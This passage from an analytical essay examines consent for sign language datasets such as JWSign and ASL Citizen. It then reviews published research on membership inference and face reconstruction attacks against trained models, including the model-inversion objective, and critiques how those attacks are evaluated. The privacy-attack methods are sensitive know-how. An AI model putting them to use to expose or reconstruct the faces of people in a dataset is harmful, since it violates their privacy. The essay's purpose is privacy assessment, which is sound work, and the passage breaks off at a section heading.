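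Signers worry about other kinds of exposure. In the survey by Bragg and colleagues (2020), 68 percent of deaf and hard-of-hearing participants worried about misuse of their videos, such as in memes or fake profiles. Forty-one percent worried about being recognised, and 35 percent about signing something personal. These are worries, not recorded harms, and asking about them may have prompted some. Most of them concern the videos, so keeping the trained model private would not address them.

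The interpreter could be harmed without any loss of privacy. Bragg and colleagues (2021) explain that the people who choose and pay for access services are often hearing, don't use the services and can't judge their quality, so they have a reason to choose the cheapest. A parliament might replace its interpreters with software trained on recordings of them. That could be a good use of public money, but an interpreter might reasonably not want to contribute without pay.

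The other premise, that harmless acts don't need permission, is also too broad. A neighbour who lets himself into an empty house, reads a book and puts everything back does no damage, but the owner can still object. Watching a public video is more like looking at a street than entering a house, and linguists who study public videos often don't ask permission. But a dataset maker also copies the video, or helps others copy it, for purposes nobody has yet decided. In the child's case, nobody can say that the video is harmless, because the people who will one day look for it, such as classmates or employers, may not have met the child yet.

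### "It is impossible to ask everyone"

One argument for not asking consent is that a good sign language translation model needs recordings of many signers, dataset makers can't find them all, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

How hard it is to ask for consent depends on the source. LC-HKSLT and BOBSL together show only a few dozen interpreters, all of whom have employers or agencies that know how to contact them. The volunteer scripture translators work through one organisation. When Gueuwou and colleagues wrote to its legal offices, they could also have asked them to pass a question to the translators. That request might also have gone unanswered, but the researchers would have tried to ask.

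Consent is harder to get for YouTube videos. Tanzer and Zhang could have messaged each channel they accepted for YouTube-SL-25, but there were over 3,000, and many owners would not have answered. The vlogger could have replied for herself, but the child's relative would have had to involve a parent. Bragg and colleagues (2021) think getting consent for videos scraped from social media may be possible, though "tricky". They point to earlier work on sharing and archiving signed videos, in which researchers went back to signers for explicit consent.

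A researcher who can't ask someone for consent isn't to blame for not asking, but it doesn't follow that the researcher may use the video. A defender can fairly reply that research ethics committees sometimes waive consent when asking is impracticable and the risk is very small, as the section on institutional review explains. But then the argument that asking is impracticable depends on the previous argument about harm. It also assumes there is no other way to get the data, and some researchers have tried other ways.

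### Datasets made by asking

*The Sem-Lex Benchmark* (2023), which presents a dataset of ASL signs, notes that researchers have paid less attention to building large, ethically sourced datasets than to developing new models. Three projects show what dataset makers can collect when they ask people first. The University of Amsterdam recorded 3D-LEX with motion capture (Ranum, Otterspeer and colleagues, *3D-LEX v1.0*, 2024). Microsoft Research and Boston University collected ASL Citizen from volunteers with webcams (Desai, Berger and colleagues, *ASL Citizen*, 2023). Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which the company described in *Nature* in November 2025, contains photographs of people from 81 countries and territories, for testing whether vision models work equally well for different groups.

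| Dataset | Size | People | Payment | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LEX | 2,000 signs, one recording each | 5 | Yes, amount not stated | Not stated |
| ASL Citizen | 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs | 52 | $30 gift card per 300 signs | Possible, but not from data already released |
| FHIBE | 10,318 photographs | 1,981 | At least the local minimum wage | At any time |

Ranum and colleagues obtained informed consent from the five signers in 3D-LEX and paid them. They note that some public datasets, particularly those from YouTube, lack such consent. The signers wore motion capture suits and sensor gloves while an iPhone tracked their faces, and they recorded 1,000 ASL signs and 1,000 signs of the Sign Language of the Netherlands. After roughly an hour of preparation, each sign took about ten seconds to record. Only one of the five had ASL as a first language, and the other four performed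 811 of the 1,000 ASL signs. Ranum and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is too small to train a useful model by itself. They also say the signers have more anonymity than in ordinary video because the published data contain no pictures. That is true when strangers view the data, but the French motion-capture experiments in the previous section suggest that the protection is limited.

ASL Citizen is the best evidence that a sign language dataset can be built by asking signers for their videos. Bragg, Glasser and colleagues (2022) first tested collecting videos from many volunteers online, in *Exploring Collection of Sign Language Videos through Crowdsourcing*. For the full project, contributors filmed themselves signing single words at home. Their videos also went into a public online dictionary, so signers benefited immediately. The dataset was the largest of its kind, and it more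 than doubled the accuracy of the best earlier models at recognising single signs. Contributors were paid ten cents a sign in gift cards, up to $300 each. At that rate, the published videos would have cost about $8,300, plus the cost of staff, software and checking.

The consent form, which Microsoft Research has published, meets the four parts unevenly. It explains who will receive the videos, warns that Microsoft may release them publicly and allows contributors to stop at any time. It also requires them to confirm that they are the person in the video, so a relative could not have submitted the child's clip. But contributors grant Microsoft a permanent and irrevocable licence to use their image and likeness in the project and "any related services", and Microsoft may use the data in commercial products without further payment. The form lists discomfort at contributing videos and seeing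 offensive clips from others as risks, but not misuse by strangers, the most common worry in Bragg's own 2020 survey. Contributors can delete their videos from the website, but Microsoft won't remove them from a dataset it has already released. Even so, contributors could read these terms and decline, which the signers in JWSign could not do.

FHIBE has the strongest withdrawal terms of the three. Participants can revoke their consent at any time, and Sony then removes their pictures. Sony also used image-generation software to paint over people in the background, who had not consented. The tradeoff is that FHIBE has only about 10,000 pictures, which is enough to test a model but far too few to train a modern one from scratch. By Raji and Fried's figures, the average face dataset after 2014 was about 250 times as large.

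3D-LEX, ASL Citizen and FHIBE would not replace web video for translation, because the first two contain only single signs and FHIBE contains no signing. How2Sign has continuous signing from people who consented, but only about a fortieth as much as YouTube-SL-25. Asking signers for consent has worked well for recognising signs, but nobody has yet shown that it can supply thousands of hours of signing for translation, though few have tried with a large budget.

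### "Deaf people will benefit"

The last argument is that sign language technology will help deaf people so much that researchers don't need to ask before using recordings of signers. Many signers want the technology. One participant in the survey by Bragg and colleagues (2020) wrote that they had had "enough of hearing access – where is sign access!", and all the comments on the project's purpose were positive. Bragg and colleagues (2021) describe situations where hiring an interpreter is difficult or impossible, such as a trip to the grocery store or an emergency. Software could also give people more privacy. In a small community, the same interpreter may work at a deaf person's divorce hearing, doctor's appointment and job interview, and then see them at a party.

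The same researchers also explain how the technology could make things worse. Many hospitals already use video interpreters because they are quicker and cheaper to arrange. When the connection fails or the screen faces the wrong way, the patient can't understand the doctor, even though the hospital appears to have provided access. Poor translation software could cause the same problem in more places.

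Researchers may also be wrong about what deaf people want. *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (2024), a Deaf-led review of more than 100 papers, found that most set out to solve communication barriers the researchers believed deaf people had. Most also used datasets that did not fully represent Deaf users. The review attributes these problems to a lack of Deaf people with a real say in the research. So when a dataset maker justifies taking recordings by their benefit to deaf people, it matters whether any deaf people agreed that they would benefit. In JWSign's case the benefit was also distant, because the models translated so poorly.

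The people in the recordings may not be the ones who benefit. Interpreters are mostly hearing, and the parliamentary interpreter may lose work. The volunteer wanted to help deaf people, specifically by teaching them scripture. The vlogger could gain a larger audience. The child, if deaf, could benefit for longer than any of the others, but had the least say. A benefit to others doesn't usually remove the need to ask. Blood banks, for example, need each donor's consent even though transfusions save lives.

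### Consent from a community

If the technology affects all signers, the agreement of the people on camera may not be enough. A woman who donates her recipe video can't agree on behalf of a deaf patient who is later given a machine instead of an interpreter. Her stories may also reveal things about her friends and relatives, who had no chance to refuse. She also shares her language with people who have often had to fight for it. Bragg and colleagues (2021) report that some deaf people feel ownership over signed languages and the research built on them, and see outsiders' projects as exploitation if hearing people gain more from them than deaf people do.

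Bragg and colleagues separate several meanings of owning a dataset, including storing it, being legally responsible for it, making money from it and having a cultural claim to it. This separation makes community consent more practical, because a university could store the videos while a deaf organisation decided which projects could use them. Bragg and colleagues suggest that deaf leadership, ownership by a deaf organisation or payments to one may ease concerns. They also expect deaf people to consider a dataset unethical if its makers collected it without the community's trust.

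It is hard to decide who speaks for the community. There are many deaf communities, and their members disagree about the technology. Bragg and colleagues say that their group does not represent everyone. A national association could approve a project that a particular interpreter dislikes, or block one that a vlogger wants to join. Community consent therefore works best as an addition to individual consent. Each signer would decide whether anyone may use her recording, and a deaf organisation would have a say in what the whole collection is used for.

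Bragg and colleagues note that public data lets deaf people with little money study their language and build their own tools, but also makes harmful uses harder to prevent. The ASL Citizen dataset goes part of the way towards community consent. Deaf researchers worked on it throughout, according to Microsoft's *ASL Citizen* page, and signers got a dictionary out of it. Under the consent form, however, Microsoft owns the research data and results.

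## Telling whether a person's video was used in training

Gueuwou and colleagues reasoned that nobody could recover personal information, such as a face, from their translation models. An outsider might still learn whether a model of this kind was trained on a particular recording. Researchers call the attempt membership inference. Recordings in the training data are members, and all others are non-members. The attacker already has the recording, runs it through the model and guesses from the model's behaviour whether it is a member. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, described the basic attack, which needs only black-box access, and showed that it could work on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon.

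### When a yes or no is sensitive

Confirming that a person's video was used in training is usually harmless. Learning that a company trained a model on a woman's recipe video, for example, reveals little about her. Confirmation becomes sensitive when everyone in the training data shares a trait that some of them would rather keep private. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) gives the example of a hospital's training data, where membership reveals that the person was once a patient there. Membership would be just as revealing if the data contained only deaf people or only members of one faith.

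Someone who already has a signing clip learns less from finding out that it was used in training, because the clip already shows the person signing, and a clip from JWSign also shows them translating scripture. It is more worrying if someone can find out whether any recording of a person was used. Suppose an employer has two holiday photographs of a job applicant and could use them to check whether a model's training data included any recording of him. If the data came entirely from a religious organisation, a yes would disclose his religion, which the photographs do not.

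If a dataset's maker has published a list of its videos, anyone can check whether a clip is on it. JWSign's index and YouTube-ASL's list of video IDs can both be searched this way. Membership inference attacks, which try to determine from a model's behavior whether it was trained on a given clip, matter mainly for models whose developers keep their training data secret.

### How the guess works

A model often has a lower error, or loss, on its training examples than on similar examples it wasn't trained on. To test the recipe video, an attacker could run it through a translation model and compute the loss from the probability the model assigns to the real English caption. The simplest attack classifies the clip as a member of the training set if the loss is below a fixed threshold.

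A fixed threshold makes many mistakes because some clips are easier than others. A slow, clearly signed clip with common words can have a low loss even if the model was not trained on it. Attackers therefore often compare the loss with that of a reference model, a similar model trained without the clip. Shokri and colleagues instead trained a classifier to distinguish a model's outputs on its training data from its outputs on other data.

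It is usually easier to tell whether a video was used in training when developers train on few examples and go through them many times. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that large language models are harder to attack because their developers train on many examples and go through them only a few times. Text translation models are closely related to sign language translation models. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), the attacker had difficulty identifying individual sentences used to train text translation models, although the models leaked some information under other conditions.

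An attack's true positive rate is the share of members it correctly labels as members, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Loosening the threshold for labelling someone a member raises both rates. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the attack gives a randomly drawn member a higher score than a randomly drawn non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. An attack can have a fairly good AUC and still identify almost nobody with confidence, so researchers also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

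### An attack that sees only text

Video language models take a video and a question and return text. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (April 2026), Song, Cao and colleagues attacked one such model, LLaVA-Video, using only its text output.

The researchers asked the model to describe each video twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.8. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0 it always picks the most probable word, and at 0.8 its wording varies. The researchers expected that for a training video, the description at 0 would be close to the caption used in training and the one at 0.8 would be further from it. They measured how similar each description was to the caption and took the difference. They also measured the video's length and amount of motion, because long or busy videos produce unstable descriptions whether or not they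 were used in training.

The test used 350 videos from the model's published training data and 350 videos from another dataset, VideoChatGPT, as non-members. The researchers trained a small classifier on some of the 700 videos and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for both from random guessing.

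The attack used information an outsider might lack, since it needed the caption paired with each video and its classifier learned from videos already known to be members. The larger problem is that members and non-members came from different datasets, which Song and colleagues matched for length but not for motion, subject or caption style. Because the classifier received the amount of motion directly, it could have told the datasets apart partly without using the model. The researchers acknowledge that such differences may remain, and they did not test how much each measurement contributed.

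This kind of flaw has misled researchers before. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight published test sets and beat the best reported attack on every one with simple methods that did not use the model. In one set, the members were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members were pages about events from 2023 onward. At a 5 percent false positive rate, a classifier based only on word counts identified 94.7 percent of members, while the best reported attack identified 43.2 percent.

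So the 0.68 is probably an overestimate of how much the model leaks about single videos. It still bears on JWSign's premise that the models only turn signing into text, because text-only output doesn't rule out leakage. The researchers protect the signers better by keeping their trained models private than by limiting the output to text, since an attacker has to be able to query the model.

### Attacks on other video models

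In *Vid-SME*, Li, Yu and Wang (2025) attacked video language models using somewhat more access. Their attacker can see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, but not its parameters. The attack gives the model a video forwards and then backwards and measures how uncertain the model is each time. Reversing a video should increase the model's uncertainty more if the video was in its training data.

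Li and colleagues' results show how much the choice of non-members matters. The AUC reached 0.84 for a model trained on one dataset of film clips when the non-members came from a different dataset and were almost six times as long on average. When members and non-members came from the same dataset, the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.55. The models differed too, so the dataset may not explain the whole gap. They also tried six versions of their score, and the best version varied between models. On the largest model, the AUC ranged from 0.51 for the weakest version to 0.76 for the best, and an attacker would not know in advance which version to use.

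In *VidLeaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three text-to-video models to find out whether particular videos were in their training data. The simplest version of the attack needs only the target video and the ability to request videos from the model. A captioning model describes the target, and the attacker prompts the video generator with that description several times. The attack then scores how closely the generated frames resemble the target's key frames and how consistent the generated videos are with one another. A stronger version also trains a classifier on about 1,000 videos labelled by whether they were in the video model's training data.

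Members and non-members again came from different datasets, but Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by training a "blind" classifier on the videos alone, without the generator. The table gives the AUC for each method, with the true positive rate at 1 percent false positives in brackets.

| Model | Queries only | With labelled videos | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 0.83 (12.6%) | 0.93 (49.6%) | 0.68 (3.4%) |
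| Mira | 0.78 (5.1%) | 0.87 (12.0%) | 0.82 (7.0%) |
| InstructVideo | 0.97 (62.3%) | 0.98 (45.0%) | 0.75 (2.4%) |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because both methods learned from labelled videos. For Mira, the attack adds little to what can be learned from the datasets alone. For the other two models it adds a lot, and the researchers conclude that the generators memorised parts of their training videos. However, a generator trained on one collection may instead produce videos in that collection's general style, which would resemble even clips from it that the developers never used. Testing unused clips from the same collection would show which explanation is right, but all the non-members came from other sources.

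### Asking about a person instead of a clip

The employer with two holiday photographs would need an attack that works on people. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (Öztürk and Marcel, July 2026) studies one for face recognition. The attack needs face embeddings from at least two pictures of the person, but no access to the model's parameters. Training pulls each person's embeddings closer together, so pictures of someone in the training data may form a tighter group than pictures of a stranger.

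Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 models on between 1,000 and about 206,000 people. They took members and non-members from the same collection, which removes most of the bias caused by differences between datasets. After the longest training, the best measure separated the two groups almost perfectly for models trained on 1,000 people (AUC about 1.0). For models trained on 100,000 people, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.73, or up to 0.80 when a classifier combined all four measures. Longer training also strengthened the signal. When they took non-members from other datasets, the apparent leakage rose. Profile views alone could add about 0.26 to the AUC.

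Sign language datasets are at the small end of this range. How2Sign has 11 signers, BOBSL 39 and JWSign about 1,500. The figures don't apply directly to translation models, because developers don't train those models to tell people apart. The members' pictures also came from the training collection, so new photos of them taken elsewhere might give a weaker signal. Still, a small number of people in the training data is a reason for caution.

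### What a positive answer is worth

How useful a 63 percent accurate attack is depends on what share of the tested videos were in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 videos, 100 of which were used in training, and the attack is 63 percent accurate on both groups. It correctly flags 63 of the 100 training videos and wrongly flags 37 percent of the other 9,900, or 3,663 videos. Of the 3,726 flagged videos, 63 were used in training, so a flagged video has about a 1.7 percent chance of having been used, up from 1 percent before the test.

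The attack is therefore nearly useless for picking members out of a large pool. It is more useful when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a video was used. If half the candidates were members, a positive answer would be right 63 percent of the time. An attacker could also set a stricter threshold and act only on the most confident guesses, but Song and colleagues do not report how their attack performs that way. If the InstructVideo result is accurate, an attack that catches 62.3 percent of members and wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members would give positive answers that are right about 39 percent of the time in the same pool of 10,000.

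Combining evidence from many recordings can also make training easier to detect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) showed this for text. The researchers repeated a stage of a language model's training after inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They then compared their model with a nearly identical one that had not trained on those documents. Even with this ideal reference, which no real attacker would have, the test identified only 3.8 percent of single documents at a 1 percent false positive rate. But with 13 matched pairs, it detected training on a collection 80 percent of the time at a 5 percent false positive rate.

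JWSign's average clip length implies roughly 300 clips per signer, so someone with access to a model trained on it might learn more about a signer than about any one clip. None of these studies tested that on signing.

### Using the test to check on a developer

A person who appears in a recording could use the same test to find out whether a company had trained a model on it. Öztürk and Marcel describe membership inference as an auditing tool for individuals and regulators. *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* (2024) makes a similar case for speech recognition, and suggests that a provider under investigation should have to give the auditor more access than the public gets.

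At the rates above, the test can't prove anything to a court or a regulator. If the woman in the recipe video thought there was a 1 percent chance that her video was used, a positive result would raise that to only 1.7 percent. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better attacks wouldn't solve the problem. To show that a positive result is unlikely to be a false alarm, she would need to know how the model would behave if the company had trained it without her video. She doesn't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain the model. Testing the model on newer videos instead would bring back the problem of mismatched datasets.

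Membership tests can also mistake a near-copy of a record for the record itself. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a test designed to give 1 percent false positives flagged 99.7 percent of news articles that were not in a model's training data but had near-copies there. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already warned in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that a company could discredit an auditor in front of a judge by pointing to errors on similar samples. These errors matter less to a depicted person than to someone claiming that a company used one exact file, because the woman in the recipe video is still in the training data if the company trained on a trimmed re-upload.

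Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of sound evidence. The first is extracting a substantial part of the recording from the model, which the next section covers for faces. The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern added to the data before it is published. The third is a random marker. For example, a vlogger could add a random nine-digit number to her captions and later compare its probability under the model with that of every other number she might have drawn. If she treats a rank in the top 1 percent as evidence of training, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, provided the number has not affected anything else in the training data.

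Markers and watermarks only work if the uploader adds them before the company collects the video. In the recipe example, the woman on camera would depend on her friend, who uploaded the video, having thought to add one. Detection also requires a model that has learned the marker and an interface that shows the probabilities. Wang and colleagues point out that if developers reduce memorisation to protect the people in their data, those people will also find it harder to detect that a developer used their recordings.

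## Recovering a face from a trained model

Unlike someone testing for membership, who already has the recording, someone trying to recover a face starts without one and hopes to get a picture of a person out of a trained model or out of numbers that a model computed. Gueuwou and colleagues called this impossible for their translation models because the models only turn signing into text. Researchers study three kinds of recovery, and whether the claim is right depends on the kind.

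In the most direct kind of recovery, a generator (a model that produces pictures or video) reproduces a clip from its own training data. In face embedding inversion, an attacker takes the embedding that a face recognition system stores for somebody and rebuilds the face from it. The person must be enrolled in the system but need not be in any training data. In model inversion, an attacker tries to learn what the training data looked like by searching for an input that makes a trained model give a chosen output, such as a name. Model inversion matters most for JWSign because it can work on models that never output a picture.

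### Generators that repeat their training clips

A text-to-video model usually combines what it learned from many clips. If it has memorised one, storing details of that clip beyond the general pattern, the right prompt can bring back something close to the original, including the face. The clearest demonstration is with still images, where Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2023 extracted near-copies of training pictures from image generators, including photographs of individual people. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) examines the same problem in video, and the VidLeaks study in the previous section found signs of memorisation in two of three video generators.

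We can't tell from Carlini's pictures or the VidLeaks scores how often a video generator reproduces a recognisable private person. VidLeaks measured how similar the frames were, and two frames can be similar because they share a room and a camera angle. The risk to signers probably depends on how many of them are in the training data. A generator that learned signing from the 11 people in How2Sign would have only 11 appearances to work from, so a viewer who knew one of them might recognise that person in the output even if it copied no single clip.

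### Rebuilding a face from its embedding

Face recognition systems usually store embeddings instead of photographs, and many people have considered this a privacy measure. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it protects people, using four recognition models, two of them built to resist inversion. The attack had a person's stolen embedding and the recognition model that produced it, but not the person's photograph or name. It also had a face generator trained on celebrity pictures. It generated many faces, kept the few whose embeddings were closest to the stolen one, and adjusted them until their embeddings nearly matched it.

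A picture can pass one recognition model's test without looking much like the person. Wang and colleagues therefore compared each rebuilt face with other photographs of the same person and averaged the results from all four models, three of which were not used in that attack. For the two resistant designs, 84 to 93 percent of the comparisons matched. When they compared randomly generated faces with the Labeled Faces in the Wild photographs, the rate was below 1 percent for three of the four models. Ten people who viewed faces rebuilt from one of the resistant systems picked the right person out of three about 81 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing.

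An attacker may not need the embedding, because some systems let a user submit a picture and return a score for how well it matches an enrolled person. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, used only that score to reconstruct faces. Starting from an average face, they made small changes, moved in whichever direction raised the score, and repeated this tens of thousands of times for each person.

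To check the results, the researchers took pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and replaced one photograph in each same-person pair with the rebuilt face. ArcFace, the model they had attacked, still sorted 99.8 percent of pairs correctly, the same as with real photographs. FaceNet, which they had not attacked in that run, sorted 92.2 percent correctly, compared with 99.2 percent for real photographs and 50 percent for guessing.

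An embedding is therefore closer to a photograph than to the rough description of a person's appearance discussed earlier. Gueuwou and colleagues used a toolbox to compute one for every sign language clip so they could count the signers. Neither attack study tested that toolbox, but if a similar attack worked on it, anyone with the embeddings could rebuild signers' faces even after the videos had gone offline. A dataset maker can avoid this problem by deleting the embeddings after counting the signers.

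### Searching for the input that fits an output

Model inversion is like training in reverse. In training, the pictures stay fixed and developers adjust the model's parameters until it gives the right outputs. In inversion, the parameters stay fixed and the attacker adjusts a picture until the model gives the output the attacker wants. Most recent attacks adjust the picture through a face generator, and solve this problem:

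w* = the w that maximises log P(y | G(w))

The symbol y stands for the chosen output, for instance a person's name. G is the generator, which turns a list of numbers, w, into a picture of a face, G(w). Changing w changes the face's age, nose or hair. P(y | G(w)) is the probability that the model under attack gives the output y when it receives that face. The logarithm turns a product of small probabilities into a sum, which is easier to work with, and doesn't change which face is best. The best list is w*, and G(w*) is the attacker's guess at what the person looks like. Attackers usually add a second term that keeps w within the range where the generator makes realistic faces.

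An attacker with white-box access can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's probability for the target identity. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that these changes were mostly noise. In ordinary models they pointed towards other plausible faces only slightly more than random changes would. Early attacks that followed the changes directly recovered small grey faces from simple models, but this approach does badly on modern networks. Sending the changes through a generator keeps only the small part that leads from one plausible face to another.

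The generator also adds what it has learned about faces in general. It is trained on public photographs of other people, often scraped from the web, so the attack depends on another collection of faces. The model under attack steers the search towards one region of the faces the generator can make, and the generator fills in the details the model does not determine, such as skin, lighting and the exact shape of an ear. A sharp, convincing portrait is therefore not evidence that the attack has found the right person.

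### Models trained to name people

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, applied model inversion to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. They fine-tuned four models that anyone can download (LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MiniGPT-v2 and InternVL2.5-8B) on photographs paired with the question "Who is the person in the image?" and the person's name as the correct answer.

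One set of photographs, FaceScrub, has 106,836 pictures of 530 people. The researchers took the 1,000 people with the most pictures from another set, CelebA, and invented names for them because CelebA has none. This makes the CelebA test more informative, because a model could only have connected an invented name with a face during the fine-tuning. The researchers also ran the attack on pictures of dog breeds.

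The attacker had white-box access, including the parameters and a record of the model's attention to the picture at each step, as well as the question and the target name, but no photograph of the person. A name is harder to search for than a single label because the model writes it piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before. Of the four methods the researchers tried, the two that adjusted the face after each piece did worst. The best attack used the whole name at once and gave more weight to the pieces for which the model relied most on the picture. Once a model has written "Candace Cameron", for example, the final "Bure" may follow mostly from the text and reveal little about the face.

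With either whole-name method, more than 95 percent of the final faces led the model to output the target name. The researchers note that this alone does not mean the attack succeeded, since the model may give the right name for a face that looks like someone else. They therefore checked the faces using a classifier trained on the same photographs, Google's Gemini 2.0, and people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Gemini and the human raters saw the rebuilt face beside four real photographs of the target and answered yes or no to whether it was the same person. The table gives the share of rebuilt faces that each of the three accepted.

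| Attacked model | Photographs | Classifier | Gemini 2.0 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | CelebA | 45% | 67% | 61% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | FaceScrub | 38% | 61% | 57% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | FaceScrub | 25% | 55% | 53% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | FaceScrub | 15% | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | FaceScrub | 13% | 32% | 54% |

Nguyen and colleagues' abstract gives their highest human acceptance rate, 61.21 percent, which covers one model and one set of photographs. Another reason for caution is that the human ratings barely change from model to model. Gemini accepted almost twice as many of LLaVA's FaceScrub faces as of Qwen's, while human raters accepted 57 percent of LLaVA's and 54 percent of Qwen's. That pattern would make sense if unsure raters often said yes, but the researchers don't report how often raters accepted a stranger's face.

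The size of the human study is also unclear. The paper reports 4,240 participants for FaceScrub and 8,000 for CelebA, exactly eight for every person in each dataset. The attack also kept eight faces per person, so these look like counts of faces rather than raters.

The researchers also attacked LLaVA-v1.6-7B and MiniGPT-v2 as released, without fine-tuning. They asked each model for the person's name and searched for a face that would make it answer with a celebrity's, such as "Beyoncé". The paper shows pairs of pictures in which the rebuilt face resembles the celebrity, but it gives no success rate. Celebrities also appear in many web pictures. A public model that can't name Lionel Messi from a photograph, like the one in the section on identification, has little connection between his name and face for an attack to exploit, and it would have even less for a private signer.

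### Who decides whether the face is right

Most studies of attacks that rebuild faces from face recognition models judge the results with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs. A rebuilt face counts as a success if this classifier gives it the right name. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that the second classifier often shares the attacked model's mistakes. An attack can exploit quirks of the model and produce a face that no human would connect with the target. A classifier that learned the same task from the same pictures is likely to have some of the same quirks.

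Researchers gave the standard evaluator rebuilt faces that they had already labelled as failures. In one set-up, it still accepted 89 percent of them as the target. It accepted less than 1 percent of ordinary photographs of strangers with randomly assigned names.

Ho and colleagues then re-scored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0. On real photographs, Gemini recognised the same person about 94 percent of the time and wrongly matched two different people about 4 percent of the time. These are five of the set-ups:

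| Attack | Private photographs | Pictures the generator learned from | Standard evaluator | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ (web photographs) | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ (web photographs) | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces (faces in works of art) | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ (web photographs) | 88.7% | 48.5% |

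The table also shows how much the generator contributes. IF-GMI almost never produced the right face when its generator was trained on art, although the standard evaluator accepted nearly three-quarters of the results as correct. PLG-MI did much better when its generator was trained on images from the same collection as the private photographs.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, also found that the score depends heavily on the evaluator. They gave the same rebuilt faces to a standard classifier and to a robust one, trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to a picture, which makes it rely more on visible facial structure. When the model under attack was an ordinary recognition model, the standard classifier accepted 82.3 percent of the faces and the robust one 46.3 percent. The result reversed when the model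 under attack had also been trained to be robust, with the standard classifier accepting 43.0 percent and the robust one 90.1 percent. The researchers treat neither classifier as definitive.

According to one study, published tests understate how much trained models leak about the faces they learned from, because researchers keep using one attack with fixed settings. After simple changes to the attack, its success rate, as measured by the standard classifier, rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent against a model with a well-known defence, and from 82.3 to 96.9 percent against an undefended model. A low score may therefore mean only that the attack was poorly suited to the model.

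Even allowing for both criticisms, the leak is substantial. In the attacks on FaceScrub models that used a generator trained on FFHQ, Gemini accepted between 27 and 47 percent of the faces as matches, which its 4 percent false-match rate can't explain. It accepted fewer than 80 percent in all 27 set-ups. So an attacker who has the parameters of a recognition model trained on named people gets a recognisable likeness in about three attempts out of ten, and more often if the generator was trained on similar photographs.

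A comparison with people outside the training data would make these figures more reliable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, call for such comparisons in research on text. They found that one language model correctly produced the last ten tokens of Wikipedia passages outside its training data about 24 percent as often as those of passages inside it. Counting only the training passages would have overstated what the model had memorised. For faces, researchers could run the same search with names that the model never saw and count how often judges accept the result. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends combining several measures because no single one establishes that an inversion succeeded.

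### Text output and the signers in JWSign

The JWSign translation models produce only text, but that doesn't guarantee that faces can't be recovered from them. LLaVA and the other three vision-language models also produce only text, and Gemini accepted between a third and two-thirds of the faces rebuilt from them. An attacker with the parameters measures how the probability of a text changes as the input picture changes, and uses a separate generator to draw the picture.

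A sign language translator differs from the attacked models in its training text. Nguyen and colleagues paired each photograph with a name, so the model had to learn what distinguishes one face from hundreds of others. A translator is trained on recordings paired with sentences. If 20 people sign the same sentence, the correct translation is the same for all 20, so training rewards the model for ignoring who is signing. The model still has to use the face for grammar, but it can do that without telling one signer from another.

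Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* that most attacks recover a typical picture for a label, so what they reveal depends on the label. If the label is a person, the picture shows roughly what that person looks like. If it is a disease, the picture shows what the disease generally looks like, which is public knowledge. If the label is the sentence "put the bread in the oven", the typical input would be somebody signing it, with a face determined by the attacker's generator.

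This protection has gaps, because a caption can contain a name. A vlogger who opens every video by signing who she is gives the model pairs much like those in the vision-language study. A sentence may also be paired with only one clip, so recovering the input for that sentence would mean recovering that recording. Li and colleagues studied this harder goal for pictures and found that even the strongest attacks could not recover many of the training pictures.

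None of the attacks in this section targeted a sign language translation model, so any conclusions about such models are inferred from models that are similar in some ways and different in others.

### A corpus of 1,500 signers and a corpus of one

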